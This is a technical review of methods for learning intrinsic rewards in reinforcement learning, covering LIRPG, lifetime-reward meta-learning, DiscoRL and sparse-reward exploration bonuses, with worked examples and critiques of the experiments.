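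In Boxes, Dabney and Barto started from a random reward and adjusted it over 30 lifetimes. Agents using the learned reward averaged about 461 meals per lifetime, against 446 with the best they compared from exhaustive search and 395 with a simple hand-written reward. The learned reward was less reliable than these averages suggest, since it did very well in some layouts and badly in others. In Hungry-Thirsty, learning took more than 100 iterations, and the resulting reward came close to the hand-written and exhaustively found rewards without matching them. Learning the reward took minutes instead of hours.

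In a simpler task, walking through three rooms to a goal, the learned reward matched one that combined the goal reward with potential-based shaping from the optimal value function. Dabney and Barto also tried using the optimal value of each state and action as the reward. This reward did worse than the random one their search started from, because the agent stayed in a loop of states with positive values, like the bicycle agent that rode in circles.

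The gradients tended to grow without limit or vanish as they passed back through the agent's lifetime, a familiar problem in training neural networks over long sequences. The search also had local optima, with more of them in harder tasks. A lifetime without any fitness gave no gradient, so in Hungry-Thirsty the search took a partly random step after such a lifetime.

### One update at a time

In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) wanted a method that could improve a neural-network agent during its first attempt at a task. They described learning intrinsic rewards for learning agents as an open problem, which leaves out Dabney and Barto's method, although that method worked only on small tables and changed the reward only between lifetimes. Zheng and colleagues' algorithm, LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient), differentiates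 through just one policy update.

The policy has parameters θ, and the intrinsic reward is a neural network with parameters η. After an episode, the agent updates its policy with the sum of the two rewards:

θ′ = θ + α Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ), where Gₜ is the return from rₑₓ + λrᵢₙ

This is the ordinary policy-gradient update, with λ setting the weight of the intrinsic reward rᵢₙ relative to the extrinsic reward rₑₓ. LIRPG then changes η to increase Jₑₓ(θ′), the expected extrinsic return of the new policy. The reward network affects this return only through θ′, so the chain rule gives

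∂Jₑₓ(θ′)/∂η = ∂Jₑₓ(θ′)/∂θ′ · ∂θ′/∂η

The last factor comes from differentiating the policy update. The old parameters θ and the extrinsic reward do not depend on η within this one step, so both drop out. What remains is

∂θ′/∂η = αλ Σₜ [ Σᵢ γⁱ⁻ᵗ ∇rᵢₙ(sᵢ, aᵢ) ] ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

with the inner sum running from step t to the end of the episode. For each action, it adds up how the intrinsic rewards that followed it would change with η, since those rewards determined how strongly the update reinforced the action.

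The other factor, ∂Jₑₓ(θ′)/∂θ′, is an ordinary policy gradient that uses the extrinsic reward alone. Strictly, estimating it requires a new episode with the new policy. To avoid that cost, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and correct for the change of policy, a technique called importance sampling:

∂Jₑₓ(θ′)/∂θ′ ≈ Σₜ Gₜᵉˣ ∇π(aₜ | sₜ; θ′) / π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

Here Gₜᵉˣ is the extrinsic return from step t. Multiplying the two factors compares the direction in which an intrinsic reward changed the policy with the direction that would raise the extrinsic return. LIRPG increases the intrinsic reward where the two directions agree and decreases it where they conflict. The agent then gathers another episode and repeats both updates.

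### A two-action example

Suppose an agent chooses once between a good action with an extrinsic reward of 1 and a bad action with a reward of 0. Its policy is a softmax over two scores, called logits, and its only parameter x is the good action's logit minus the bad action's. The probability of the good action is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so at x = 0 the agent is equally likely to choose either action. Both intrinsic rewards start at zero, and the step size α and the weight λ are both 1.

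The expected total reward is p(1 + g) + (1 − p)b, where p is the probability of the good action, and g and b are the intrinsic rewards for the good and bad actions. Its derivative with respect to x is p(1 − p)(1 + g − b), which is 0.25 at the start. The policy update therefore moves x from 0 to 0.25, which raises p from 0.5 to 0.562.

If g had been slightly larger, x would have moved further, by 0.25 for each unit of g. At the new policy, the extrinsic return rises by 0.562 × 0.438, or 0.246, for each unit of x. The meta-gradient for g is the product,

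0.246 × 0.25 ≈ 0.062

and for b it is −0.062. With an outer step size of 1, the intrinsic rewards become 0.062 and −0.062, so the gap between the two actions grows from 1 to about 1.12. The next policy update is 12 per cent larger than it would have been, and the probability of the good action reaches 0.629 instead of 0.622.

This is a small benefit, and a larger learning rate would have had the same effect. An intrinsic reward can't do anything more useful when there is only one decision and the reward is immediate. It can do more in a long episode, because it can reward an early action as soon as the agent takes it, while the extrinsic reward may arrive much later and be mixed with the effects of other actions.

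A real agent tries one action and works from the result instead of computing these averages. If it tries the good action, x moves to 0.5 and the formulas above give an estimate of 0.235 for g. If it tries the bad one, the extrinsic return is zero and so are both estimates. On average, the gap between g and b grows by 0.118 per update, close to the exact 0.123, but all of that growth comes from the half of the trials in which the agent earned a reward.

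A NIPS reviewer of *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) asked whether importance sampling could make the gradient too large. In the example, a very large policy step raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.622, so the correction multiplies the usual gradient by the ratio of new to old probability, 1.24. Zheng and colleagues used an initial step size of 0.0007 on Atari and limited the size of the gradients, so the ratio was probably close to 1 most of the time. Another reviewer found the derivation "hardly convincing" and wanted theoretical support for updating the policy and the reward on different objectives. The paper has no convergence theorem like the one for PGRD.

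### Results on Atari

Zheng and colleagues added LIRPG to A2C, a policy-gradient method that also learns a value function to reduce noise, and trained agents on 15 Atari games for 50 million steps. They chose games that A2C was known to play well but didn't learn so fast that there was little left to improve. Besides plain A2C, they compared LIRPG with two hand-designed intrinsic rewards. One was a live bonus, a constant reward for each step the agent survives. The other was pixel-SimHash, a bonus for screens the agent has seldom seen, which was missing from an earlier version of the paper. The gains below are percentages on a scale normalised by human scores:

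| Compared with | Games where LIRPG scored higher | Median gain | Smallest and largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 15 of 15 | 14 | 2 and 189 |
| A2C with live bonus | 13 of 15 | 6 | −11 and 179 |
| A2C with pixel-SimHash | 14 of 15, and level in one | 7 | 0 and 62 |

The largest gain in every row came from the game UpNDown. In many of the other games, a constant bonus for staying alive, which takes one line of code, accounts for a good part of the advantage over plain A2C.

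The comparison also favours LIRPG because it was tuned more than the baselines. For each game, Zheng and colleagues tried six values of λ and four values of a second setting, then plotted the best result. They left A2C at its default settings and chose one live bonus for all 15 games after trying four values on two of them. Plotting LIRPG's best result creates the same upward bias as keeping the winner of an exhaustive search. If LIRPG had no effect and all the averages varied independently, the best of its 24 settings would still beat plain A2C in 24 games out of 25, and the chance of winning all 15 would be about 54 per cent. Winning every game is therefore weak evidence that LIRPG helps. The larger gains are more convincing, but Zheng and colleagues don't report retesting the chosen settings in fresh runs.

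The search also required a lot of computation. If each of the 24 settings had five runs, it used six billion steps per game, compared with 250 million for A2C. LIRPG also needs two more networks, one for the intrinsic reward and one to estimate the extrinsic return, although on Atari they share most of their layers.

To see what the reward network had learned, Zheng and colleagues froze it after a good run on each game and recorded its output for another 100,000 steps. The reward for most actions varied a lot during play, so the network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions. The agent chose actions more often when their average reward was higher. A useful reward would produce this pattern, but so would a network that largely copied the policy.

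### Delayed rewards in simulated robots

The second set of tests used five bodies from the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. The agents learned with PPO instead of A2C. To make the task harder, Zheng and colleagues delivered the accumulated extrinsic reward only every 10, 20 or 40 steps, while the intrinsic reward was available at every step. They ran each agent ten times for a million steps and used the same LIRPG settings for every body, so these results don't have the selection problem of the Atari tests.

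With a delay of 20 steps, LIRPG significantly improved on PPO in four of the five tasks. It did worse on Ant, and the paper doesn't explain why, as one reviewer complained. The live bonus, this time with the best of four values for each task, helped on Hopper and Walker2d, but LIRPG beat it on four tasks and matched it on HalfCheetah.

Zheng and colleagues also trained policies on the intrinsic reward alone. Performance was similar to that with both rewards in three tasks, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. A live bonus alone could not have produced these results, since it gives the agent no reason to move forward. The results are less surprising given the scaling in the MuJoCo tests, where the extrinsic reward was multiplied by 0.01 while the intrinsic reward could range from −1 to 1. The intrinsic reward may therefore have guided most of the learning even when the agent received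 both.

These agents still depended on the extrinsic reward, because it trained the reward network. The tests also provide little evidence about sparse rewards. The accumulated reward came late, but it arrived reliably every 20 steps, and its size reflected how well the body had been moving. In the twenty-step corridor, an untrained agent would almost always receive zero reward, so LIRPG would have no gradient to follow.

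### Later tests of LIRPG

Zheng and colleagues called their A2C and PPO baselines "reasonably state of the art" in 2018, but the gains may not hold for newer agents. Later researchers have mostly used LIRPG as a starting point or a baseline.

Zhang, Stadie and Ba (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, treated the reward's parameters, η, like the hyperparameters of a learning algorithm, judged by the extrinsic return. They derived the full meta-gradient and showed that LIRPG keeps only one of its terms. One of the terms LIRPG sets to zero is the effect of η on the current policy through all the earlier updates, so it can miss rewards that improve the return only after many updates. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) extends the method to learning across whole lifetimes.

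Zhang and colleagues instead fed weights from the reward network into the final layer of the policy network, so that the policy changed directly with the reward. The gradient could then pass through this connection without going back through learning updates. On the standard MuJoCo tasks, without added delays, their method finished above both LIRPG and PPO in all the environments they tested, averaged over five runs, though in several it was behind during the first half of training. They also tried potential-based shaping and found no measurable effect on final performance.

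*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) reports more favourable results for learned rewards in general. It trains a reward network on a family of related tasks, using only their sparse rewards, and then tests it on new tasks from the same family. PPO agents improved substantially with the learned reward, while agents trained on the sparse reward made little or no progress. However, the reward network had already learned from other tasks, whereas LIRPG has to learn its reward during the same run in which the agent uses it.

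*Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) lists the need for careful tuning among LIRPG's main problems, along with its sensitivity to how the intrinsic reward and the policy updates interact. A multi-agent experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combined the extrinsic reward, LIRPG's learned reward and a novelty bonus, and the best weights in a grid search were 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495. If the weights follow the order in which the paper lists the rewards, the learned reward had about one-fiftieth of the extrinsic reward's weight, which is within the range that Zheng and colleagues searched on Atari.

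## Intrinsic rewards learned across many lifetimes

LIRPG evaluates an intrinsic reward by its effect on the next policy. Exploration usually lowers return at first and raises it many updates later, so a meta-gradient computed over one update can have the wrong sign for a useful exploration bonus.

Suppose an agent lives for 50 episodes and chooses one of two objects in each. The known object always gives a reward of 0.2. The new object gives 1 in half of all lifetimes and −1 in the other half, and its value never changes within a lifetime. An agent that always takes the known object earns 10 over its lifetime. An agent that tries the new object once and then always takes the better one earns, on average, 0 from the trial and 49 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2) from the remaining episodes, or 29.4 in total.

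Now add an intrinsic bonus b for turning towards the new object while its value is still unknown. With the policy and step size of LIRPG's two-action example, the bonus moves x, here the new object's logit minus the known object's, by 0.25b. The new object pays 0.2 less than the known one on average, so each unit of x changes the next episode's expected return by −0.2 × 0.25, or −0.05. The meta-gradient for b is therefore

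−0.05 × 0.25 = −0.0125

and the outer loop lowers the bonus, although exploring would almost triple the lifetime return.

Looking two episodes ahead would be enough if the agent could switch objects at once, but a policy-gradient learner changes gradually. Suppose the learner would otherwise always take the known object, and after a lucky trial its chance of choosing the new one rises by one percentage point per episode. The average gain then takes ten more episodes to make up for the 0.2 lost on the trial.

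### Short-horizon bias

The same problem arises when an algorithm tunes a neural network's learning rate. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied methods that choose the learning rate to minimize the loss after a limited number of updates. With noisy gradients, a large learning rate makes the weights jump about in directions where the loss is steep, but speeds up progress in directions where it is shallow. Cutting the rate damps the jumps and lowers the loss immediately, while the effect of slower progress in the shallow directions shows up much later. Even with a horizon of 100 updates, the methods chose learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude.

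A short horizon does no harm if short-term and long-term interests agree. In the simplified problem that Wu and colleagues analysed, the greedy choice was optimal when the gradients had no noise or when every direction was equally steep. In exploration, short-term and long-term interests conflict.

### Lifetime return as the objective

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, first posted in 2019, Zheng, Oh and colleagues went back to the lifetime objective of the optimal rewards framework and optimised it by gradient ascent. They looked for the reward parameters η that maximise

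J(η) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

where the r's are extrinsic rewards and the sum runs over a whole lifetime, across episode boundaries. The expectation is over tasks, chance events and the agent's random starting policy. The agent learns by policy gradient from the intrinsic reward alone. Each new lifetime starts with a fresh policy, so the reward function is all that carries over.

The reward function is a recurrent neural network, which has an internal state that it updates at every step. Its input is the lifetime's history so far, including states, actions, extrinsic rewards and the ends of episodes. The internal state persists from one episode to the next, so the reward for a square can depend on whether the agent went there ten episodes ago. The policy depends only on the current state, and earlier episodes can affect it only through changes to its weights.

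The exact meta-gradient is

∇J(η) = E[ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θₜ) ∂θₜ/∂η ]

where Gₜ is the extrinsic return from step t to the end of the lifetime and θₜ are the policy's parameters at that step. The last factor depends on every policy update so far, and a lifetime can contain thousands. Zheng and colleagues therefore cut the derivative off after five updates. To keep later rewards in view, they estimated the return as

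Gₜ ≈ rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(τₜ₊ₙ)

Here τ is the history and V is the *lifetime value function*, a second recurrent network that predicts the extrinsic return over the rest of the lifetime.

In the example with two objects, and without discounting, V could be 49 after a trial that gave a reward of 1 and 9.8 after a trial that gave −1. The average is 29.4, compared with 9.8 for an agent that took the known object in its first episode. The benefit of exploring appears in V as soon as the agent has tried the object, so the outer loop doesn't have to differentiate through 49 episodes to find it. But V predicts what agents with the current reward function go on to collect. If they don't yet move to the better object after a trial, the trial has no value. The outer loop presumably has to find rewards for exploiting a discovery before it can find rewards for exploring.

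### The training loop

Training goes through these steps:

1. Draw a task from the distribution and give an agent random policy weights.
2. Let the agent act for 4 to 16 steps, depending on the domain, and compute the intrinsic reward for each step from the history.
3. Update the policy with those intrinsic rewards.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the agent has made five updates.
5. Differentiate back through the five updates and change η so that actions with a high estimated lifetime return become more likely.
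6. Move the predictions of the lifetime value function towards the new estimates of the return.
7. Carry on with the same agent from step 2. When its lifetime ends, discard the agent, keep both networks and return to step 1.

Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel, averaged their meta-gradients and made 200,000 updates to η for each domain. They then trained new agents with the finished reward function and averaged the results over 30 random seeds.

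### What the rewards encouraged

The experiments used four sets of tasks on small grids:

| Domain | Episodes per lifetime | Maximum steps per episode | What the agent has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | 200 | 100 | Where an invisible goal is |
| Random ABC | 50 | 10 | What objects A, B and C are worth |
| Key-Box | 5,000 | 100 | What three boxes are worth, and that a key opens them |
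| Non-stationary ABC | 1,000 | 10 | Which of A and C is currently good |

In Empty Rooms, the goal stays on one square of a four-room grid for a whole lifetime. Agents with the learned reward improved faster than agents with only the extrinsic reward or with the extrinsic reward plus a bonus for seldom-visited squares. Until an agent found the goal, the learned reward favoured squares the agent had not visited, a curiosity-like preference that emerged because it helped in these tasks. Afterwards, the learned reward favoured going back to the goal. The bonus for seldom-visited squares and another hand-designed bonus, based on prediction errors, kept rewarding exploration after it had stopped being useful.

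Random ABC resembles the example with two objects. In each lifetime, the value of A is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0 and C from 0 to 0.5. Always going to C earns 0.25 per episode on average. An agent that knows the values of A and C and picks the better one earns about 0.40, but a first visit to A gives zero reward on average. Zheng and colleagues found that the learned reward did nearly as well as a strategy they wrote by hand, which tries A, then C, then repeats the better one. In one lifetime, A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1. The intrinsic reward led the agent to A in the first episode and, in the second, to whichever of A and C it had not tried. From the third episode it favoured A, and it was negative for B throughout.

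In Key-Box, the agent must fetch a key before it can open a box, and the positions of all the objects change every episode. That gives more than three billion states, far too many to visit. The boxes' values have the same ranges as in Random ABC. Agents with the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box. Picking up the key gives no reward, and opening a random box gives zero on average across lifetimes, so a new agent has little reward to learn from. Agents with the learned reward became nearly optimal. The need for a key was the same in every lifetime, so the reward function could store it.

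In the last domain, the task changes. One of A and C is worth 1 and the other −1, and these values swap every 250 episodes. Agents with the learned reward recovered from a swap faster than the others. A few episodes before the swap, the intrinsic reward for whichever of the two the agent currently preferred turned negative, which made the policy more random and easier to change. The swaps always came at the same times, and a recurrent network can learn such a schedule, so the experiment doesn't show that a learned reward would help with changes that come without warning.

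Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the lifetime history as input, performance fell in every domain. Replacing lifetime return with the return of a single episode lowered performance in every domain except Empty Rooms. The exception makes sense because a successful search there is rewarded in the same episode. In the other domains, an agent may have to end an episode with a bad object to learn that it is bad, and an episode-based objective counts only the loss.

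The comparison with exploration bonuses favors the learned reward function, which was trained over many lifetimes before the test, while the agents using bonuses started each lifetime with no knowledge of earlier ones. Training in Random ABC ran for 200,000 updates, each using five stretches of four steps from 64 parallel lifetimes, for a total of at least 256 million steps. A lifetime there lasts at most 500 steps, so the reward function was trained on more than 500,000 lifetimes.

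### Transferring a reward or a policy

A fairer comparison is with methods that also learn from many lifetimes. Zheng and colleagues tested two that pass on a policy rather than a reward. MAML learns starting weights from which a policy can adapt to a new task in a few updates. RL² trains one recurrent policy to maximise lifetime return, so that it adapts through changes in its internal state. Agents from both did well from their first episode because they could already move around the grid. An agent with a learned reward started with a random policy and had to learn to move around first. It still overtook MAML and ended about level with RL², but RL² did better over the whole lifetime.

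If the next agent will have the same body and the same kind of task, passing on the policy is the better choice. The case for passing on a reward depends on what happens when the agent changes, which the researchers tested in three ways in Random ABC. They reversed the actions, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down. They also added four diagonal moves, and replaced the actor-critic agents, the policy-gradient learners for which the reward had been optimised, with Q-learning agents. The reward function remained useful in all three tests without further training. Policies from MAML and RL² did badly with reversed actions because they had learned which actions to choose. The researchers could not apply these policies to agents with extra actions or a different learning algorithm.

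Zheng and colleagues describe this as the difference between knowing what to do and knowing how to do it. The reward in Random ABC mostly carries facts about the tasks, such as that B is never worth visiting, and any learner can use those. A reward tuned for one agent can be useless for another when it mostly compensates for a weakness peculiar to that agent, as the bonus for neglected actions did in Foraging. The tests show that the Random ABC reward helps a Q-learner, not that it is the best reward for one, and they cover a single five-by-five room.

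In later work, learned rewards transferred only partly to new tasks. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* trained its reward function by ordinary reinforcement learning, without meta-gradients. The learned reward helped agents on tasks from the training family but worked poorly on types of task not seen in training. The task rewards were sparse only in the final tests, so the outer loop had more information to learn from than the agents later trained with the learned reward.

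Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for a much simpler reward, with twelve numbers that set how much reward the agent gets for new views, pickups, drops and opening or closing things. He selected it on two tasks involving keys and doors, then tried it on a third. Averaged over training, agents with this reward solved the third task 46 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent with the task reward alone and 6 per cent with a novelty bonus. A hand-designed reward that singled out the right key and door reached 77 per cent. Metoyer also retrained agents on one of the original tasks with a new action that reset the reward's internal state and immediately gave the agent reward. Their average success fell from 83 to 14 per cent. The search had never included such an action, so it had not selected for rewards that could withstand one.

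### Truncation, compute and the supply of tasks

The lifetime value function corrects only part of the short-horizon bias. It estimates the long-term results of an action, but the derivative still covers only five policy updates. An intrinsic reward therefore gets credit for changing the agent's actions during those updates and, through the value function, for the later results of those actions, but not for changes in behaviour that appear only after dozens of updates, as when an agent practises a skill that it can't yet use. In Empty Rooms, the five updates span 40 steps of a lifetime that can last 20,000.

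The discount factor shortens the outer loop's horizon further. Zheng and colleagues set it to 0.99 per step for the outer objective, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37 per cent of an immediate one and a reward 500 steps ahead for less than 1 per cent. A Key-Box lifetime can last 500,000 steps, but at every point the outer loop is in effect maximising return over the next few hundred. This may also be why the intrinsic reward in Non-stationary ABC turned negative only a few episodes before each swap.

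Differentiating through a longer window of updates takes more memory or computing time, because the computer must store or recompute the intermediate results of every update. A full derivative also may not help. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) compared short windows with differentiation through entire, deliberately shortened training runs. The full derivative gave much better final results on small regression datasets but made little difference on the image dataset Fashion-MNIST. The paper speculates that harder problems have many local optima of similar quality, where the search can get stuck regardless of the window's length.

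The method also needs enough related tasks to learn from, and the tasks must be similar enough for one reward function to work for all of them. On a grid, a program can generate them by moving the goal. A designer with a single expensive task, such as one robot in one warehouse, would have to build a simulator that varies the task in the right ways. Zheng and colleagues describe their four domains as proofs of concept, and all four fit on a small grid.

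### Learning the update rule instead

Besides the reward function, an outer loop can learn other parts of an agent's learning algorithm. *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes several systems that do this, including a 2018 method by Houthooft and colleagues that learned a loss function from the agent's history. Learned Policy Gradient, which Oh, Hessel and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), went further by learning both what an agent should predict and how it should use the predictions. It was trained only on toy environments, where it learned its own substitute for value functions, but it could then train agents to a non-trivial level on Atari games.

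*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presented the successor, DiscoRL. Five of its nine authors had worked on the lifetime rewards. A DiscoRL agent outputs a policy and a set of extra predictions that have no meaning at first. A neural network called the meta-network takes in the agent's predictions, actions and rewards and produces targets for both outputs. The agent learns by moving its outputs towards those targets. The meta-network starts out random, so the agent's learning is random at first too. Many agents share the meta-network, each in its own environment, and the outer loop updates it using the meta-gradient of their performance. By the end, the extra predictions carried information about coming events, such as large rewards.

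Oh and colleagues learned one rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games and a second, Disco103, from those games plus two further collections. They tested both on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, none of which was used in discovery, and report that the rules beat or rivalled the best existing algorithms across their benchmarks. The rules also worked for agents with larger networks and more data than those used in discovery, and performance rose with the number and variety of training environments.

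| What the outer loop learns | What a new agent begins with | Changes it has coped with |
|---|---|---|
| A policy (MAML, RL²) | Skills and a way of searching | New tasks of the same kind |
| A lifetime reward | A random policy and guidance about this kind of task | Reversed or extra actions, Q-learning |
| An update rule (DiscoRL) | A random policy and a general way to learn | New games, observations, actions and network sizes |

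The differences result largely from the inputs. A lifetime reward function takes in the states of the environment, so it can store the fact that keys open boxes, but it is useless where the states look different. DiscoRL's meta-network receives information about the environment only through the agent's predictions, actions and rewards. It can therefore work in almost any game, but a new agent has to learn for itself what keys are for. The two could be combined, since an update rule needs rewards and a learned reward function can supply them.

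DiscoRL takes a lot of compute to produce. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that discovering Disco103 used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, with agent lifetimes of 20 to 200 million steps. Disco57 needed roughly 34 billion steps over its 57 games. Gaspard asked whether random neural networks could serve as training environments, which would remove the need for human-designed tasks. He learned a rule from 16 such environments in about 225 million steps. On all six familiar games he tried, it beat an untrained rule but lost to DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning from the 2010s.

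Disco103 scored below DQN on four of the six games. On LunarLander it averaged 94 to DQN's 188, but on Q\*bert it averaged 874 to DQN's 409. This is one of the few independent tests of the rule, but it was small. It used five agents per game, each trained for 4 million steps, with small networks that received a short list of numbers instead of images. DiscoRL had discovered the rule using image-based agents trained for far longer, so the result mainly suggests that the rule's advantage does not carry over to small agents with short training runs. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) applies Disco103 to another unfamiliar setting, cooperative tasks in which each agent's updates change what its partner learns from.

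None of these experiments compares a lifetime reward with a learned update rule on the same tasks. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, found a "severe lack of comparison" even among the methods for learning algorithms. For now, the choice depends on whether the designer expects the agents or the tasks to change. A learned reward suits a series of different agents facing one family of tasks, while a learned update rule suits agents facing tasks with little in common.

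## Learning an intrinsic reward when the extrinsic reward is almost never seen

A reward function trained over many lifetimes can store what earlier agents learned. An agent with a single hard task has no earlier agents to learn from, so its outer loop can use only the extrinsic rewards the agent itself collects. Until the agent collects one, LIRPG and similar methods have no information for improving the intrinsic reward.

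### A product with a zero in it

LIRPG's meta-gradient is the product of two factors, one of which estimates how a change in the policy would alter the extrinsic return. Every term in that estimate is multiplied by an observed extrinsic return, so if all the returns in the batch are zero, the meta-gradient is zero and the intrinsic reward does not change.

In the twenty-step corridor, 1,000 random episodes have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including a success. An outer loop that updates after every 1,000 episodes would therefore make about a thousand updates, on average, before one changed anything. Computing the exact gradient instead of sampling it would barely help. The chance of success is the product of 20 probabilities of one half, so its derivative with respect to the logit of any one choice is (1/2)²¹, or about one in two million.

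Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, prove a general bound of this kind. If the probability of a reward at any step is at most ε, the size of the policy gradient is at most

εRκ / (1 − γ)

where R is the largest possible reward and κ is an upper limit on the size of ∇ log π. As ε goes to zero, so does the gradient. As written, the theorem requires the same ε for every policy, which doesn't fit the corridor, because a trained agent there earns a reward every 20 steps. For an untrained agent, though, the gradient is as small as the theorem suggests.

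When every extrinsic return is zero, a critic can still produce nonzero updates to the intrinsic reward, but these updates aren't useful. Zheng and colleagues trained a value network as a critic to help estimate the extrinsic return. A new value network makes arbitrary predictions, so comparing them with returns of zero moves the intrinsic reward in arbitrary directions. As the network trains on these zeros, its predictions approach zero, and so do the updates.

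The policy still changes during this time, because LIRPG starts the reward network with random weights and trains the policy on the rewards it outputs. In the corridor, mostly positive outputs would reward the agent for staying in the episode, which here means choosing correctly, while mostly negative outputs would teach it to end the episode on the first step.

### Late rewards and rewards never reached

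Researchers use "sparse" both for rewards that are delayed and for rewards that the agent almost never sees. Zheng and colleagues called their delayed robot tasks a sparse-reward setting, but their agents gathered 2,048 steps before each round of updates, so each batch contained about 100 rewards with a delay of 20 steps and about 50 with a delay of 40. In the corridor, 2,048 steps of random actions cover about 1,000 episodes and almost never include a reward.

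A learned intrinsic reward can spread a delayed extrinsic reward over the actions that led to it, but only if the agent reaches the extrinsic reward at least once.

The outer loop needs returns that differ between episodes, so this can also happen when every return is the same nonzero value. An untrained chess program that loses every game to a strong opponent gets the same result each time, which gives the outer loop no basis for preferring one way of playing over another.

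### Learned rewards on sparse tasks

Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* (2022), tested learned rewards on three small tasks between these extremes, where an untrained agent finds the reward rarely:

| Task | What the agent must do | Training episodes | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Walk 20 squares to the right within 40 steps | 30,000 | 20 |
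| Room | Reach the far corner of a four-room grid within 30 steps | 30,000 | 20 |
| Line with keys | Pick up the one correct key out of ten, then reach the goal | 50,000 | 30 |

Each task had a second version with a distractor, a place where the agent could collect a reward of 0.01 instead of the 1 available at the goal.

They compared plain training with two existing kinds of learned reward, their own adaptation of LIRPG and a method based on SORS. SORS ranks the agent's episodes by extrinsic return and trains a reward network to reproduce the ranking. It uses no meta-gradient, but it has the same weakness, because episodes that all return zero are tied.

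Their own method, EXPLORS, adds two terms to the extrinsic reward. The first is a learned reward. Its update multiplies by the extrinsic return minus a critic's prediction, so it too stops when every return is zero. The second is a bonus for unfamiliar states, which in the chain was

1 / √(1 + n)

where n is the number of earlier visits. It pays 1 on the first visit, 0.5 after three visits and 0.1 after 99. The bonus keeps the agent searching until it finds a reward, and the learned term then has something to work with. The learned term needs only samples of the agent's behaviour, so it also works with Q-learning, which LIRPG does not.

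On every task, EXPLORS did better than all the alternatives, including versions of itself with only the bonus or only the learned reward. Devidze and colleagues report the scores only as learning curves. They attribute the weakness of LIRPG and SORS to the fact that neither has a component that makes the agent explore. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) repeats this explanation. The evidence against LIRPG itself is indirect, because they tested an adaptation of it that does not differentiate through the agent's actual updates.

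The distractor caused a different failure. On the line with keys, both existing kinds of learned reward, and the learned part of EXPLORS on its own, did worse than plain training when there was a distractor. The reason is easier to see on the chain, where an agent that moves at random earns a reward at the goal in about one episode in 1,500. The distractor is only 15 squares away in the other direction, and the agent earns a reward there about 17 times as often. The first nonzero returns therefore nearly always come from the distractor, and a learned reward that reinforces whatever led to them makes the agent more likely to go back there.

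Devidze and colleagues also compared the methods mathematically, in a simplified chain without the time limit. Let n be the distance to the goal and m the length of the dead end on the other side. Their theorem gives these numbers of steps for learning an optimal policy:

| Reward | Steps needed | With n = 20 and m = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic only | At least 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 524,288 |
| With a learned reward | At least 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 524,288 |
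| With a novelty bonus | n(n + m + 2) | 1,240 |
| With both | At most n + m + 2 | 62 |

The two exponential figures are wrong for this chain. The proof counts only one successful path of each length, but an agent that can step back after a mistake can succeed by a great many paths of the same length. An agent moving at random reaches the goal before it reaches the end of the dead end about two-thirds of the time, and its first success takes about 1,200 steps on average.

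The exponential figures do hold for the twenty-step corridor, where a mistake ends the episode. The Q-learner needed about 2.1 million episodes there, half of them before its first success. Even a perfect learned reward, which could convey everything from that first success at once, would eliminate only the roughly one million episodes that followed.

### Novelty bonuses and the noisy television

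Hand-designed curiosity bonuses avoid the zero because they pay for something the agent can always measure. Counting visits works on a small grid, but in a large environment almost every state is new. Researchers often use prediction error there instead. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, describe one such bonus, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). One network turns each observation s into a list of features φ(s). A second network, f, predicts the next features from the current ones and the action a, and the bonus is half the squared error:

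½ ‖ f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′) ‖²

As the agent revisits a place, the predictions usually improve and the bonus shrinks. Random network distillation (RND) is a simpler method that trains one network to imitate the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialised network. It rewards the agent for observations where the imitation is poor.

These bonuses substitute the designer's assumption that the reward lies somewhere unfamiliar for the missing signal. This assumption works very well in the corridor, because every correct choice leads to a square the agent has seen less often and every wrong one ends the episode. But in a building with a thousand empty offices and one charging dock, the agent would get as much bonus for each office as for the dock.

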